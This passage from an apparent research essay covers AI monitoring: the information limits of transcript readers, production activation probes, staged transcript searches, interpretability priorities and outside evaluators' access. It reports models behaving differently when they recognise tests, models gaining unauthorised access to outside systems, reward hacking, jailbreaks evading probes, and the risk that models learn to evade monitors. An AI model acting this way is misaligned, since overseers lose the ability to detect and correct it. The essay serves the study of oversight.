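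I(Z; g(T)) ≤ I(Z; T)

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The open model can make information in the transcript easier to extract, but it can't restore what the closed model never wrote. If two runs produce the same text for different internal reasons, the reader will have the same activations for both.

Suppose a closed model sabotaged 100 coding tasks and made honest mistakes on 100 others. In 40 of the sabotaged transcripts, the text contains a sign that never appears in the honest ones, and the other 60 look just like honest mistakes. A perfect reader would rank those 40 above every honest transcript and guess on the rest, so its AUROC would be

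0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70

If a newer model wrote down less of its reasoning and the sign appeared in only 10 sabotaged transcripts, the best possible AUROC would fall to 0.55. A probe on the closed model's own activations isn't limited by what the model writes down, but it could still miss the sabotage for other reasons.

A learned map between the reader and the closed model wouldn't remove the limit, because fitting it would require the closed model's activations. The reader is therefore best suited to detecting harm that is visible in the text. In Bakker and Louizos's safety tests, for instance, a classifier had labelled the responses by reading them, so another text reader could in principle reproduce those labels without the target's activations. Detecting deception that leaves no trace in the transcript would require access to the target itself.

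### Probes in production

Developers can run every tool in the table, but those they describe using in production are mostly ordinary probes. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe the standard method as logistic regression on one layer's activations, trained on labelled examples. The probe computes

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

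where h is the activation, w and b are learned, and p is the estimated chance that the example belongs to the class of interest. If w · h + b is 2, for instance, p is 0.88. A variant first gives the model a description of what to look for, then probes the activations that result.

The main advantage of a probe is that it needs little computation. For an 8-billion-weight Llama model, a probe on one layer multiplies 4,096 pairs of numbers. A separate reviewer model of that size would need roughly 8 billion multiplications to read a single token, about two million times as many. The probe can use activations the model has already computed, so it is practical for a developer to check every response.

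Google DeepMind and Anthropic both use probes as a first filter and send suspicious cases to a language model. Kramár and colleagues described Google DeepMind's version in 2026, and *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* compares the two. Google DeepMind's probes read one middle layer, check only the user's input and focus on cyberattacks, while Anthropic's read all layers, check the input and output together and focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's system did well against people trying to break it. In Google DeepMind's tests on the harder cyber domain, existing jailbreaks got past every method more than 1 percent of the time.

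OpenAI monitors its own internal traffic in a similar way. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes activation probes as "layer 0", followed by a model that reviews cases, an agent that investigates them, a further automated investigation, and people who respond.

Having a second model review a probe's alarms can remove many of the false ones, which can outnumber the real ones when unsafe responses are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million responses are unsafe, and a probe flags 90 percent of these and 1 percent of the safe ones. The reviewer model then confirms 95 percent of the unsafe responses it receives and wrongly confirms 1 percent of the safe ones. Together they catch 855 unsafe responses and raise about 100 false alarms, so about 90 percent of the final alarms are real. But the reviewer may misjudge the same harmless text that the probe does. If it wrongly confirmed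 20 percent of the safe responses it received, there would be about 2,000 false alarms and only 30 percent of the final alarms would be real. Neither percentage accounts for the 100 unsafe responses that the probe missed, which never reach the reviewer.

Anthropic ran a staged search of transcripts after its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the first stage scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, about 2 percent of the total. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. It used text rather than activations, but here too the second stage could find only what the first had passed on.

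Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's deployed probes look for misuse by users. *AI safety at the frontier* points out that neither system addresses misalignment, including the possibility that reinforcement learning teaches a model to evade the probe. Other work has begun to address misbehaviour by the model itself. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating. Goodfire also built probes to detect reward hacking.

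A developer who wants to transfer a probe to a new model can use its own previous model as the source, because it has that model's activations and monitoring records. The developer can also train copies of the new model to misbehave, which outsiders can't do with a closed model. These copies could supply the examples of misalignment that a learned map needs, if their behaviour resembles misalignment that arises without deliberate training.

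### What interpretability teams now work on

The two best-known industrial interpretability teams have moved away from analysing models component by component. Google DeepMind's team explained its change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. The team was disappointed with progress towards fully reverse-engineering networks, and most existing techniques worked poorly on large models, long chains of thought and agents. It now chooses a concrete safety problem and a measurable task that stands in for it, then tries the simplest methods first, including prompting, steering, probing and reading the chain of thought.

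Two of its reasons directly affect the choice of tool. The first is self-repair. When a researcher removes one part of a network, other parts compensate, so ablation doesn't clearly show what the removed part did. The second is that classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features generally didn't handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary probes, though the team had expected them to. The team still considers sparse autoencoders useful for finding things nobody thought to look for.

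The main example in *A Pragmatic Vision* is Anthropic's steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to zero, apparently because it recognised the tests. The researchers built a direction for this recognition from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the activations. Misaligned behaviour returned at a rate of about 8 percent. *A Pragmatic Vision* acknowledges that it is difficult to show that behaviour revealed in such experiments was there all along and is not a side effect of steering. An outsider who ran the original tests through an ordinary interface would have recorded a rate of zero and had no way to check it.

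A year later, Anthropic described its own change of direction. Lindsey explains that its team had mainly tried to decompose models into interpretable components and describe how they interact, but now prioritises work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team aims to monitor misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour, since investigations of incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

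These decisions show that the two laboratories expect directions and probes to be more useful than lists of components inside their own models. They are not evidence that directions or probes transfer between different developers' models, because the laboratories can build tools directly on each new model and so need transfer less than anyone else.

### What outside reviewers can check

METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed Anthropic's safety claims under very different terms of access. Anthropic claims in its *Risk Report* (2026) that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the misalignment section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the internal version of the report. They could check the argument for gaps and see examples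 that Anthropic had withheld from the public, but they could not run their own experiments for the review or search the model's activations for something Anthropic had missed.

The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The withheld examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

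METR had much better access for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), because Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether any redaction affected its findings.

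On October 15, Anthropic also announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and office space. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis. Whether the six can read activations depends on which tools Anthropic's risk team uses. If those tools include interpretability software, METR could become the supervised evaluator in the table, although Anthropic would be granting that access voluntarily.

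Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR can't provide real oversight of Anthropic because it has too few staff, close social ties to the company and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Giving METR more access would not remove this objection, but publishing tests that others could repeat would partly answer it.

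Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not yet make structured, standard claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Access to activations would not solve these problems by itself. An evaluator could check a claim such as "this probe catches 80 percent of sabotage attempts at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000" only with examples of sabotage and a say in how the test is run. Evaluators also need time and computing power, and Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that they are short of both.

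In a September 2026 essay that Gyges quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier AI company to give embedded evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check safety practices, report incidents and help assess both finished models and the training that produces them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this immediately, without waiting for the other companies.

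Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers' reports to the AI Office cover how well their models can be monitored, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. Neither these reports nor the pledge that Gyges quotes guarantees outside evaluators permission to read a closed model's activations, let alone change them.
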